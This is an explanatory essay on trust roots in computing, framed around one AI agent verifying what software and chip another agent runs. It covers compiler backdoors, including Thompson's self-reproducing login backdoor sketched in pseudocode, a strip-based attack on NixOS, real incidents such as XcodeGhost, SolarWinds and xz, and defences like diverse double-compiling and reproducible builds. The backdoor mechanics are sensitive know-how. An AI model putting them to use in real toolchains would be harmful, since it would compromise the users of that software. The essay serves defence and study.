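# The regress of trust roots, from compilers to hardware supply chains

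## Trust roots and the problem of checking the checker

A trust root is a component at which a chain of checks stops, because nothing else checks it. Trust roots matter in computer security because the tools people use to check programs and chips are themselves programs and chips that somebody could have corrupted. Suppose two AI agents, A and B, belong to different companies, and A is about to send B confidential data. B says it is running program P on chip C. A's company has read P and is satisfied that P deletes the data after use, so the remaining question is whether B is actually running P on C.

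P began as source code, text that programmers write and other people can read. A chip cannot execute that text, so a compiler, which is itself a program, translates it into a binary, a string of ones and zeros that encodes instructions for a particular kind of chip. To refer to one exact binary, engineers compute its hash, a short number that a public formula derives from the file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and for a sound formula nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. To sign a message digitally, the holder of a secret key uses it to compute a signature from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the message came from that holder and has not changed since.

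B can therefore send A a signed message containing the hash of P. A learns only that someone with B's key signed a message containing that hash, which B could do while running a different program. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) encountered this problem in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* when describing how a machine should load a program securely. Their machine computes the program's hash and uses it as the program's identity, but they add that anyone who trusts a machine to run P must also trust it to report truthfully that it is running P. AI agents still have this problem. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model on tampered infrastructure.

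### What A relies on

Suppose A tries to close the gap and trace B's statement down to the metal. A then relies on all of the following.

- The source code of P. A's company has read it, and may have missed something.
- The compiler. It could put instructions into the binary that appear nowhere in the source, and Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on the subject described a compiler that does this and keeps the evidence out of its own source as well.
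- B's operating system, the program that starts other programs and gives them memory and access to devices. It can alter P while P runs. If A asks for the hash of the running program, a corrupted operating system can return the hash of a clean copy on the disk.
- The firmware, which is software stored in the device itself. It runs first when the power comes on and loads the operating system, so it can change whatever comes after it.
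- The design of chip C, which may contain circuitry that its published description leaves out.
- The factory, which may have built something other than the design.
- A's own tools. A checks B's signature with a program, on an operating system, on a chip, and all of these have the same kind of history as B's. If A's software prints "valid" for every message, nothing B does makes any difference.

Real systems have more components to verify. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that runs agents on rented servers and lets users verify the software beneath and around an agent. The items to verify include a monitor program, a graphics processor, the software that coordinates the agents, the agent's code, the language models, the small add-on files that adapt them, and the user's inputs. Firmware and part of the operating system's core load before any of the agent's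 code.

Other schemes check less. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), an architecture for agents that work across organizations, compares an agent's model, its tools and the hash of its standing instructions with approved values just before the agent runs. It does not measure the binary, its software container or the host machine, because the work is a code-level simulation without those layers. The comparisons also run in the same process as the rest of the simulation. These limits are reasonable for a simulation, but in a deployed system a corrupted host could feed the checker the approved values.

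### From design files to a packaged chip

The last part of the list, from chip design to factory, is itself a supply chain. Engineers describe a circuit in a hardware description language, which looks much like ordinary source code, and they usually buy some finished blocks from other firms. Design software converts the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other software then converts the netlist into a layout, which specifies the shape and position of every transistor and wire.

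The design company then sends the layout files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips from customers' designs. The foundry or a specialist supplier uses the files to make a set of masks, each carrying the pattern for one step of production. The foundry uses light to print these patterns onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, forming the transistors first and then layers of metal wiring on top. Technicians test the wafer and cut it into chips. A packaging plant, often run by a different company in a different country, encloses each chip in a case with electrical contacts and tests it again. Somebody also has to load the firmware and, in many chips, secret keys.

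A company that designs chips without owning a factory sees its own files at the start of this process and a sealed part at the end. It learns about the steps in between from other firms' reports and from tests on the finished part. B's company, which only bought chip C, usually knows less, and A's company knows even less.

### The trusted computing base

Some components can misbehave without harming A. The network between the two agents can lose or delay B's signed message, but it cannot forge one. Security engineers have separated such components from those that can do harm since the US military began putting classified files on shared computers. The second edition of the Orange Book, a standard first published in 1983, named the security-relevant portions of a system the trusted computing base (Department of Defense, 1985). Its glossary defines this base as all the protection mechanisms,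 in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. Under the standard, designers should also keep the base as simple as its job allows, so that people can analyze and test it.

Lampson and colleagues also stress smallness, defining the trusted computing base as the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as opposed to a much larger amount that can misbehave harmlessly. In one of their examples, the storage holding a signed message stays outside the base because the signature would expose any change to the message. They qualify this slightly by noting that a broken component outside the base may cause the system to refuse a request it should have granted, though it should never cause the system to grant one it should have refused.

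In the broadest sense, the trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure or subversion would break a security guarantee. This includes the compiler that built P, even if the compiler never ran on B's machine. The Orange Book anticipated this in a sketch of future requirements above its highest grade, most of which it described as beyond the technology of the day. One requirement was attention to the correctness of the compilers, assemblers and loaders used in development, and of the underlying hardware. Another was a check on people, which called for a trusted facility staffed only by those with security clearances.

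"Trusted" is an odd word here because it sounds like praise. Ross Anderson's standard textbook, *Security Engineering*, follows the US National Security Agency (NSA) in defining a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an NSA employee seen selling key material to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet is trusted but not trustworthy. In the same sense, A trusts every item on its list whether it wants to or not. A can try to shorten the list or look for evidence that the remaining items are trustworthy.

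Definitions of a trust root tend to blur the two words. *Roots of Trust*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes roots as highly reliable components that must be secure by design because they are inherently trusted. That is a requirement on the manufacturer, and A still has to find out whether the manufacturer met it. NIST prefers to put roots in hardware so that malicious software cannot tamper with them, but this does not protect against a malicious chip maker. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), a proposal for naming AI agents, is more explicit about where its checks end, defining a trust root as an organization that vouches for agents and their capabilities.

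### Agrippa's trilemma

The difficulty is much older than computers. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a Greek handbook of skepticism from around the second century AD, Sextus Empiricus lists five patterns of argument for suspending judgment, traditionally credited to an earlier skeptic named Agrippa. Three of them cover the ways an argument can go once a skeptic asks for a proof of a proof. The reasons may run back forever, each needing another. They may go in a circle, so that a reason depends on the claim it should support. Or the speaker may stop and assume something. Philosophers now call this Agrippa's trilemma. *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement* argues that the three patterns trap an opponent only in combination, since each blocks an escape that the others leave open.

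All three turn up in software. For the regress, suppose A distrusts the binary of P and examines it with a disassembler, a program that turns binaries back into readable instructions. The disassembler could be built to hide parts of the binary, so A examines it with a second one, and must examine that one with a third. Computers have existed for less than a century, so the chain cannot be endless. A eventually runs out of time or money and stops at a tool it has not examined.

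This circularity is common among compilers, because developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and build each new version with the old one. A reviewer could compile such a compiler's source code with the existing binary and get an identical binary. But a corrupted compiler that can reproduce itself would also pass this test, because the test relies on the compiler being checked.

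The system described by Lampson and colleagues shows where the checking can stop. When one of their machines starts, a small program in read-only memory computes the hash of the next program and compares it with a single stored hash. The machine signs its messages with a private key it received at installation, and an administrator vouches for that key. Nothing in the machine checks the read-only program, the stored hash or the administrator. Lampson and colleagues say explicitly that they take the hardware and the local operating system as trusted.

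Sextus raises several objections to stopping at an assumption. An opponent has an equal right to assume the opposite. Assuming a true claim instead of proving it makes it suspect, and assuming a false one leaves the argument on an unsound foundation. Finally, if assumptions are allowed, one could assume the conclusion and skip the proof. This last objection applies here, because if A may assume that the maker of chip C is honest, it could instead assume that B is honest and skip the check.

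I think the engineer's answer has to be that assumptions differ in how hard they are to violate. B's company could swap P for another program this afternoon. The chip's maker would have had to prepare a deception before C was sold, perhaps in a part that thousands of other customers also own and may test. Unlike raising a doubt, carrying out an attack requires actions that can be expensive or leave traces. This gives A a reason to prefer one stopping point to another, though it would not satisfy Sextus, who wanted a proof.

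A white paper on microelectronics from the NDIA, a US defense-industry association, describes "zero trust" as the principle that no component or actor should be trusted by default or in isolation, and focuses on verification, detection and response. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't end the regress, because the equipment that does the verifying is also a component that somebody supplied.

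### Trust in intentions

A's reliance on a foundry has several parts. A relies on the competence of the foundry's engineers, who may make mistakes that leave a chip with a defect. Ordinary defects can be hard to find, but nobody designed them to escape a test. A also relies on physical law. Transistors have to switch as physics predicts and signals have to travel no faster than light, and no company decides whether they do. Beliefs about mathematics are similar. Someone may discover how to construct two files with the same hash and keep quiet about it, but no supplier can change the mathematics.

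The remaining trust is trust in intentions, which means relying on a party that could cheat undetected and assuming it chooses not to. For example, the foundry could perhaps add a circuit that A would never find, and A assumes it hasn't.

Philosophers of trust draw a similar line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting people means relying on them to be both competent and willing, and accepting the risk of betrayal. A broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but cannot betray anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether self-interest, goodwill, moral commitment or some other motive makes a person trustworthy, but for A the motive hardly matters. If a foundry could cheat without being found out, anyone relying on it is trusting its intentions, whether it behaves well on principle or from fear for its reputation, though that fear is a weak restraint on cheating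 that nobody can detect.

The same entry observes that the more one person monitors and constrains another, the less their relationship counts as trust. Security engineering mostly moves in that direction, replacing reliance on a supplier's willingness to act honestly with checks. Thompson doubted how far this could go. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* opens by suggesting that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than any statement that it is clean. Some arrangements fall in between. Relying on at least one of a hundred unconnected strangers to be honest still requires trust in intentions, but much less than relying on a single foundry does.

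For the chain to stop at something other than a party's choice not to cheat, it would have to stop at a fact that no party controls, such as a mathematical proof or the outcome of a physical measurement. But A would have to establish that fact with its own computer and instruments, which other people made.

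## How a compiler can hide a backdoor from its own source code

A's company has read P's source code, and it could also compile P itself instead of relying on a ready-made binary. In the early 1970s two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, worked out how an attacker could get around this precaution.

Karger and Schell probed Multics, an operating system that many people could use at once, to show its manufacturer, Honeywell, that the system needed better security. Their report, *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis* (1974), describes several kinds of trap door, a hidden change that lets an intruder back into a system. Engineers now usually call this a backdoor. An intruder can put a trap door directly into a binary, where nobody reading the source code will find it, but it disappears the next time somebody compiles that source. The Pentagon's contract therefore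 required Honeywell to hand over the source code so that the customer could recompile the system, as Karger and Schell recall in *Thirty Years Later* (2002).

Karger and Schell suggested getting around recompilation by putting the trap door in the compiler. Most of the innermost part of Multics was in PL/I. A tampered PL/I compiler could detect that it was compiling one of those modules and add a trap door to the binary without showing it in the printed listing. The compiler was itself a PL/I program, so it could do the same when compiling its own source, and the trap door would survive recompiling the compiler. They estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out, since the attacker would have to know the compiler's design in detail. They thought a foreign agent would regard even several hundred times their own costs as trivial.

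Karger and Schell tested whether a planted change would reach customers, though they didn't build the backdoored compiler itself. They put a trap door into the Multics development system at MIT that was harmless until someone changed one instruction. Honeywell then shipped it to the Pentagon. According to Karger and Schell, nobody found it until about a year after their report came out, although the report had hinted at it. An audit at General Motors found it because it returned an odd error. They also say the compiler idea led to a rule for the Orange Book's top grade, requiring developers to build new versions from source with a strictly controlled compiler.

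### Thompson's three stages

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, read about the idea and built it. He made it the subject of his Turing Award lecture in October 1983, published the following August. By then he could no longer identify the report he had read, so he cited an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers for the reference. Karger and Schell sent him a copy.

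The lecture begins with a programming game, which is to write a program that prints its own source code. This looks impossible at first, because any text the program prints has to be inside the program, along with the instruction to print it. The solution is to store a template of the program with a gap in it, and fill the gap with the template. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, gives an example in the language Python:

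```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The text between the outer quotation marks is the template. Python replaces `%r` with a quoted copy of the template and turns `%%` into a single percent sign, so the output is the line above, character for character. Thompson needed two properties of such programs: they are easy for another program to write, and they can carry any amount of extra text, which they reproduce along with the rest.

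In his second stage Thompson shows how a compiler can contain a fact that its source code has lost. Programmers writing in the language C type `\n` where they want a new line, and the compiler has to replace those two characters with the number that stands for a new line. Suppose the compiler's authors want to add `\v` for a vertical tab, whose number is 11. Their compiler is itself a C program, and they change it in two steps:

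```
first version:   if the letter after the backslash is v, use 11
second version:  if the letter after the backslash is v, use '\v'
```

The second version looks circular because it defines `\v` as `\v`. The old compiler would stop with an error, since its binary has no code for handling `\v`. But a compiler built from the first version replaces `'\v'` with 11, so it can compile the second version, and the resulting binary also contains the 11. The compiler's developers can now discard the first version. Every later compiler will get the 11 from the binary that compiled it, although the number no longer appears anywhere in the source. Thompson says the compiler has "learned" it.

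Thompson's third stage uses the same route to pass on malicious code. His target was `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords. He altered the compiler so that any `login` it compiled would accept a master password as well as the user's own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this alteration, so he added another one, aimed at the compiler itself. In outline, the altered compiler worked like this:

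```
infected_compile(source):
    if source is the login program:
        add code that accepts the master password
    if source is the compiler:
        add a full copy of both these tests
    return ordinary_compile(source)
```

The line that adds a full copy is where the self-reproducing program comes in, because the infected binary has to carry the text of its own malicious part in order to insert it again. Thompson compiled the altered source once with a normal compiler, installed the result as the official compiler, and restored the clean source. From then on the outcome of a compilation depended on which binary performed it:

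```
clean login source    + infected compiler  ->  login with a master password
clean compiler source + infected compiler  ->  infected compiler
clean compiler source + clean compiler     ->  clean compiler
```

A reviewer can read both source files in full and not find the backdoor, because neither file contains it. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a person who uses untrusted code. He added that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, or even a processor's microcode, and that such changes get harder to detect at lower levels.

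### The code Thompson used

Nobody asked Thompson for his code until 2023. At a Linux conference that March, he mentioned that he still had it and had been waiting for someone to ask. Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, emailed him to ask for it, then ran it on an emulator of 1970s Unix. The file dates show that Thompson had finished the code by June 1975, eight years before the lecture.

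The attack takes up 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. The code compares each line of source text with a few fixed strings as the compiler reads it in, which is simpler than the elaborate analysis deep inside the compiler that Cox had imagined. When a line matches one from `login`, the code inserts the master password. To identify the compiler, it looks for three particular lines in order, because one of them is so ordinary that it could occur in other programs. To conceal the attack, Thompson made the malicious code do nothing when programmers asked the compiler to print the text as it stood after this early stage.

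In Cox's run, the clean compiler produced a 10,724-byte compiler from the clean source, while the infected one produced a 12,918-byte compiler from the same source. After another round, the infected compiler reproduced itself bit for bit, so recompiling it from clean source would not have exposed it. Someone with a clean copy, or a record of its size, could have noticed the extra 2,194 bytes.

Thompson arranged for PWB, another group at Bell Labs, to copy the infected compiler, and their `login` program eventually accepted the master password too. Accounts differ on how the infection ended. Dennis Ritchie, Thompson's long-time collaborator, wrote in a November 1982 newsgroup message, which Rees reposted in *Trojan horses* (1985), that it lasted several months, until someone copied a replacement binary from another system. Cox, comparing many tellings, concludes that the PWB group noticed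 the compiler getting bigger each time it compiled itself and eventually broke the cycle. Thompson recalls that they broke it without finding out what it was.

The growth came from a bug in an early version of the code, which added an extra zero byte to a stored string every time it reproduced. The version Thompson kept doesn't have this bug. The episode is therefore weak evidence that people would catch a more careful attacker, but it does show that an alert user can remove an infection without understanding it.

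A rumor later spread that the compiler had leaked from Bell Labs and that somebody had used it to log in at another company as "kt". Cox rejects this, partly because the master password only works for accounts that already exist. Ritchie had also promised that no distributed version of Unix ever contained the code, though he admitted to "considerable temptation" because the NSA was acquiring the system at about that time.

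### Recognizing the next version

Thompson's code works only if it finds a few exact lines in the source being compiled, and programmers often change such lines. If a maintainer renames a variable in one of the three lines that identify the compiler, the infected binary no longer finds a match. It then compiles the new source normally and produces a clean compiler. Neither the maintainer nor the attacker gets any sign that the infection has ended.

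Skrimstad (2018) points out in *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds* that detecting compilers in general is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly tell in every case whether another program is a compiler. But an attacker who wants to infect one particular compiler only has to recognize the later versions its developers write. Skrimstad argues that much of a large compiler can stay the same for years, which would give an infection years to spread. An attacker could also match several passages of source code in case one changes, or use the access already gained to install an updated attack.

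Modern compilers contain code that a backdoor can recognize and use as a place to insert itself. Skrimstad carried out a self-reproducing attack on the Go compiler, and Cox later wrote one that attaches itself to the function the compiler uses to read source files. After Cox deleted the malicious source and rebuilt the compiler from clean files, the compiler still changed a program meant to print "hello, world" so that it printed "backdoored!" instead. Neither experiment followed an infection through years of ordinary development, so how long one would last is unknown.

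### An attack without a compiler

A tool that never reads source code avoids this weakness. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete self-reproducing attack built around `strip`, a small utility that removes information a finished binary doesn't need in order to run. Compilers often leave such information in, including the names of functions, because programmers use it to find errors.

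Malka and colleagues targeted NixOS, a version of the Linux operating system whose developers publish exact recipes for building every program in it. The build starts from a bootstrap seed, a set of about twenty ready-made programs used to make all the others. It compiles new versions of the basic tools in several stages, using tools from earlier stages, until nothing in the finished toolset refers to the seed. In the scenario they studied, an attacker can replace one program in the seed, perhaps by breaking into the machine that publishes the seed or by persuading the maintainers to accept a new one, but can't change any source code or recipe.

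They give three conditions that a tool must meet to carry such an attack:

1. The build must rely on a ready-made copy of the tool before compiling the tool from source.
2. An existing copy must modify each newly built copy.
3. The new copy must go on to do the same job in later builds.

`strip` meets all three conditions. NixOS compiles a new `strip` from clean source and then trims it with the old one, as it does with almost every program. If the old `strip` is infected, it infects the new one during the trimming. The next stage then uses the new `strip`, so the infection persists as it does in Thompson's attack, where an infected compiler compiles the next compiler.

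The infection is a small piece of code attached to a genuine program. It runs first, then lets the program run as usual. It identifies `strip` by its file name, so it still works if the maintainers rewrite `strip`'s source. It also works on programs written in any language, whereas an infected C compiler can alter only the programs it compiles. Every infected program printed a short taunting message at startup, instead of doing the damage a real attacker might, so that infections would be easy to count.

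Malka and colleagues used their infected seed to build the complete NixOS graphical installer, and every package built successfully. Of the 3,791 programs in the installer that a user can start from the command line, 3,790 printed the message, including programs written in C, Rust, Go and Lua. The exception was the web browser Firefox, whose build recipe turns off the `strip` step. NixOS's functional tests, which operate graphical applications in a simulated computer and install the whole system from scratch, also passed, because they check whether programs do what they should and the infected programs still did.

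The experiment covered a single build of one version of NixOS on one type of processor. The prototype can't infect shared libraries or some less common kinds of executable, and other Linux distributions may not run `strip` by default. The prototype was also deliberately conspicuous. Malka and colleagues suggest that a real attacker could pass the infection only from one `strip` to the next, perhaps for years, and infect no other program until it reached the intended target. The infection would still stop spreading if the NixOS developers dropped or renamed `strip`.

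Malka and colleagues examined close to forty utilities that the NixOS build uses. Besides `strip`, one other meets the three conditions: `patchelf`, which adjusts finished programs so that they can find the libraries they need. The commands for copying and installing files might also qualify, depending on how each package uses them. Most of the rest don't normally touch finished programs. A defender who rebuilds a program with a second, independent compiler would miss a backdoor inserted by any of these utilities if both builds used the same infected one.

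### Infections found in the wild

Attackers have also infected programmers' tools in practice, by simpler methods. In August 2009 antivirus companies discovered Induc, a virus aimed at Delphi, a programming environment for Windows. When somebody ran an infected program, the virus searched the machine for a copy of Delphi and, if it found one, altered a library file that Delphi builds into the programs it compiles, as F-Secure's *0wn1ng Delphi* (2009) describes. The developer's programs then carried the virus to other people's machines. Doctor Web's *Win32.Induc infects Delphi IDE* (2009) reports that it spread unnoticed for several months because it did no damage. A later variant downloaded other malware, including a program that stole passwords.

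Induc reproduces through compilation, as Thompson's attack does, but it doesn't need to recognize its targets because it goes into every program compiled with the infected library. It sits in a library file rather than in the compiler. Skrimstad notes that the compiler's own binary stays clean unless someone builds it with an infected copy of Delphi. Anyone who compares the library file with the original can see the change, and the virus keeps a clean copy of that file on the same disk.

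XcodeGhost, discovered in September 2015, reached far more people. Xcode is Apple's official tool for writing iPhone apps, and developers in China often got it from local file-sharing services because downloads from Apple's servers were slow. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that someone had uploaded altered Xcode installers containing a malicious file, which became part of the apps that developers built. Some of those apps passed Apple's review and entered the App Store. eWeek's *XcodeGhost Malware Takes Aim at Apple App Store* (2015) reported at least 39 infected apps, including the messaging app WeChat, which had hundreds of millions of users. The security group Pangu Team later put the number at 3,418 or more. The infected apps collected information about the device and sent it to a remote server.

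XcodeGhost could not copy itself into another copy of Xcode. It spread only as far as people shared the altered installer, and a developer could remove it by installing Apple's version and rebuilding the app.

Skrimstad knew of no case of the full attack outside demonstrations, but this is hard to interpret because a successful attack would leave nothing in the source code to report. Cox suggests that attackers might not bother with it because almost nobody checks whether downloaded binaries match the published source. The people behind XcodeGhost, for example, only had to offer a faster download than Apple's.

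## Rebuilding software with independent tools

A company could test a suspect compiler by compiling the same program with it and with a second, unrelated compiler, then comparing the two binaries. But the binaries would almost certainly differ even if neither compiler inserted a backdoor, because compilers choose and arrange machine instructions differently. So a difference would not show whether the suspect compiler had done so.

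The comparison does work if the program being compiled is the suspect compiler itself. Henry Spencer proposed this in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, named the method, proved that it works under stated assumptions, and tried it on real compilers.

### Diverse double-compiling

The reviewer needs the suspect compiler's binary, its source code, and a second compiler that can compile that source. The procedure has two compilations and a comparison:

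```
stage 1 = the suspect's source, compiled by the second compiler
stage 2 = the suspect's source, compiled by stage 1
pass if stage 2 and the suspect binary are identical, bit for bit
```

This version covers the common case, in which the supplier built the compiler with an earlier copy made from the same source. If the supplier built it with an older release, stage 1 has to be compiled from that release's source.

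Suppose the suspect is GCC, a free compiler widely used on Linux, and the second compiler is Intel's. Stage 1 won't match the suspect binary, because Intel's compiler produced stage 1 and a copy of GCC produced the suspect. The two compilers generate different machine code. But stage 1 is still GCC, because it follows the instructions in GCC's source. Wheeler compares this to a tiny program that prints the result of 2+2. Two compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries will print 4.

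The same reasoning applies to a compiler, except that its output is a binary instead of a 4. Stage 1 and the copy of GCC that the supplier used were compiled from the same source, so they should produce the same bytes when given the same input. When that input is GCC's own source, the supplier's copy produces the suspect binary and stage 1 produces stage 2, so the suspect binary and stage 2 should be identical.

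If the supplier's copy was infected, it added malicious code to the suspect binary. Stage 1 does not add this code, so stage 2 is clean and does not match the suspect binary. Double-compiling thus produces the clean copy that users of Thompson's infected compiler lacked for comparison.

Wheeler also recommends a preliminary check in which the suspect compiler compiles its own source and should reproduce itself. An infected compiler passes this check too, but a failure shows that the reviewer doesn't have the right source, settings or libraries, so a later mismatch would be weak evidence of infection.

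### What the proof assumes

Wheeler used Prover9, an automated theorem prover, to derive the main result: if stage 2 equals the suspect binary, the binary does exactly what its source code specifies. The proof depends on these conditions:

- The second compiler translates the source correctly when it produces stage 1.
- The source, once correctly translated, describes a compiler that can in turn translate the suspect's source correctly.
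- The reviewer really performs both compilations, on genuine copies of the files, and the program that compares the results reports honestly.

A separate proof shows that an honest compiler will pass, given further assumptions. The supplier must have built the binary in the way it claims. The compiler must also be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and its source must not rely on features that different compilers handle differently. If the binaries don't match, at least one assumption is false, but the mismatch alone doesn't show which one, or whether the cause is, for example, a backdoor or a timestamp.

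A match also doesn't show whether the source is benign. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a Microsoft compiler that, as people discovered in 2016, was quietly adding calls to a data-collection service to the programs it built. Double-compiling would not typically detect such a feature, but it lets reviewers read source code instead of machine code, and programmers already know how to do that.

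### Trials on four compilers

Wheeler's first trial used tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the second compiler. The results didn't match at first because of two ordinary bugs. One made tcc mishandle certain small negative numbers, so a tcc built by GCC stored some constants in one byte, while a tcc built by tcc used four, although the instructions had the same effect. The other bug occurred when tcc stored ten-byte numbers in twelve bytes. It didn't set the last two bytes, so they held whatever was already in memory. After Wheeler worked around both bugs, the results were identical.

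The second trial included a malicious compiler. A researcher named Goerigk had written two Lisp compilers, one correct and one that inserted extra code when it compiled a particular login program. Each could reproduce itself from the correct source. Double-compiling produced a binary that matched the correct compiler but not the corrupted one, and a listing of the differences showed code that checked for the login program.

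The third trial tested GCC, using Intel's compiler as the second compiler. Wheeler had first hoped to check the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but Fedora had not recorded enough about the build for anyone to recreate it easily. He therefore built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4 to test instead. The binaries did not match at first because GCC's build process, contrary to its documentation, reused a library from the first stage instead of recompiling it. Once he corrected this, they matched bit for bit.

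These trials show that the method can scale to a large compiler and catch a planted trojan, but also that an innocent mismatch can cause a lot of work. The GCC trial covered only the C compiler, not the assembler, linker or operating system.

### The second compiler can be dirty

The second compiler can itself be infected or full of bugs, as long as none of its flaws affects this one compilation. Even if one does, it will usually cause a mismatch. To produce a false pass, the second compiler would have to insert exactly the malicious code that the suspect already contains, in a way that survives both stages.

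An attacker must therefore put matching trojans into every compiler that a reviewer might use. The reviewer can choose a compiler after the attack, repeat the test with several, or write a private one. A private compiler can be slow and lack most features, because it only has to compile one program. Wheeler also suggests using a compiler that predates the suspect one, if the reviewer can establish that the old copy is genuine, because its makers are unlikely to have prepared a trojan for a program that did not yet exist. The reviewer can also rename variables and reorder statements in the source before the first compilation, so that a trojan looking for particular text may not find it.

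The attacker can also target other parts of the setup, such as the operating system. A corrupted operating system could show the reviewer a clean copy of the suspect compiler while running an infected one. To counter this, Wheeler proposes shutting the machine down and reading the file directly from its disk.

### Common-cause failures

Adding more checks helps most if they fail independently. Suppose that each check has a chance p of missing a trojan, and that there is also a chance c of a common-cause failure, a single fault or conspiracy that defeats all the checks at once. The chance that n checks all miss the trojan is then

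P = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

The first term covers the cases in which the common cause occurs. In the remaining cases, a fraction 1 − c of the total, all n checks have to fail separately. With p = 0.1, the results are:

| Number of checks | c = 0 | c = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 5.1% |

These values are only illustrative, but P can never fall below c. With two checks and c = 5%, adding a third check lowers P by less than one percentage point. Halving c instead lowers P to about 3.5%. A reviewer with several compilers may therefore gain more by running one of them on a different operating system and processor than by adding another compiler on the same machine.

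The formula also assumes that, without a common cause, the checks fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption in 1986. Engineers had proposed making software more reliable by having separate developers write several versions of a program and choosing each answer by a vote among the versions. This works best if the versions make mistakes on different inputs. Knight and Leveson ran independently written versions on a million test inputs, representing about twenty years of use. When one version failed on an input, another was more likely to fail on it than if the failures had been independent. Wheeler suggests that different programmers make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a specification are harder.

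Some trojans may also be harder to catch than others. Suppose two checks always catch the same half of all trojans, and each independently misses 20% of the other half. Each check then misses 10% of trojans overall, and both miss the same trojan in 2% of cases. This is twice the rate the formula gives for c = 0, even though nobody has corrupted anything.

Wheeler argues that Knight and Leveson's experiment doesn't undermine double-compiling. Their programs had to agree on a huge range of inputs, while a double-compiling test has only one, the compiler's source. Two compilers are also extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-reproducing trojan by accident. He grants that both could mistranslate the source in the same way, and that the test would miss this. His argument works well for accidental failures, but an attacker who corrupts both compilers makes them fail in the same way on purpose,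 and the experiment doesn't measure how likely that is.

### Reproducible builds

Double-compiling checks a compiler, but A's company also needs to know that P's binary came from the source it read and that the hash B reports belongs to that binary. A's company can build P itself and compute the hash if B's company publishes P's source and exact build instructions and the build is reproducible. By the standard definition, given in *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the same files bit for bit.

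Most software did not originally meet this standard. Many programs record their build time or build folder, and some builds process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers now use a common setting that gives every tool the same fixed date. They also have diffoscope, which unpacks two versions of a file and shows where they differ.

Rebuilders also need to know which source version and build environment to use. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes reproducible software from verifiable software, for which someone can recover both from the published file alone. When Debian, a Linux distribution, builds a package, it records the build environment in a file so that rebuilders can recreate that environment.

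The largest measurements come from nixpkgs, the collection of more than 100,000 packages from which NixOS is built. For *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) attempted more than 1.3 million package builds from 29 snapshots of the collection, dated 2015 to 2024, and compared the results with the files NixOS had originally distributed. The share of identical results rose from 35% in the early years to 93% in 2024. Their earlier study of snapshots from 2017 to 2023, *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), traced about 15% of the mismatches to build dates left in the files.

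Debian's rate is higher. In May 2026 Levsen reported that rebuilders had reproduced 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in Debian's upcoming release. For security updates to the current release, the figure was 82.7%, although the failures came from just 15 source packages. These gaps matter because an attacker could choose a package that nobody can reproduce. Debian's release team now keeps a package out of the next release if it is new and doesn't reproduce, or if it used to reproduce and no longer does. Debian (2026) allows maintainers to request exceptions.

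A reproducible package protects users only if somebody rebuilds it and the users check the result. Levsen counted five or six rebuilding services for Debian and asked for more, saying that people shouldn't have to trust him alone. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, describes a tool called repro-threshold that refuses to install a package until a chosen number of rebuilders (two in the demonstration) have confirmed it with signed statements. An attacker who controls Debian's own build machines would then have to compromise that many rebuilders as well.

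### SolarWinds and xz

The well-known attack on SolarWinds, a company that sells software for managing computer networks, shows what a rebuild can catch. The attack came to light in December 2020. Intruders had placed a program called SUNSPOT on the company's build system. According to Malka and colleagues, SUNSPOT waited for the compiler to start and then rewrote a source file during the build. The code in the company's repository stayed clean, but customers received a backdoored binary.

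A reproducible build could have exposed this attack, because building the same source on an uninfected machine would have produced a different binary. SolarWinds did not publish its source, so outsiders couldn't have checked, but the company could have compared the output of two separate build systems. According to Reproducible Builds, the DevGuard project does something similar, building its software on GitHub's servers and again on infrastructure hosted for the German government, then comparing the hashes.

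The xz backdoor is harder to catch by rebuilding with independent tools. xz is a set of compression tools, and on some Linux systems the program that handles remote logins loads its library. Andres Freund, a software engineer, disclosed the backdoor in March 2024. The attacker had disguised the malicious code as test files, and a script in the packaged releases inserted it into the library during the build. That script was not in the public repository where developers reviewed the code.

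Even if the build had been perfectly reproducible, anyone who rebuilt xz from the release package would have run the same script and obtained the same backdoored library. To detect the attack, they would also have had to build from the repository and investigate why the results differed. Rebuilding can therefore show that a binary came from certain inputs, but somebody still has to check that these are the inputs people reviewed.

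### Starting from 357 bytes

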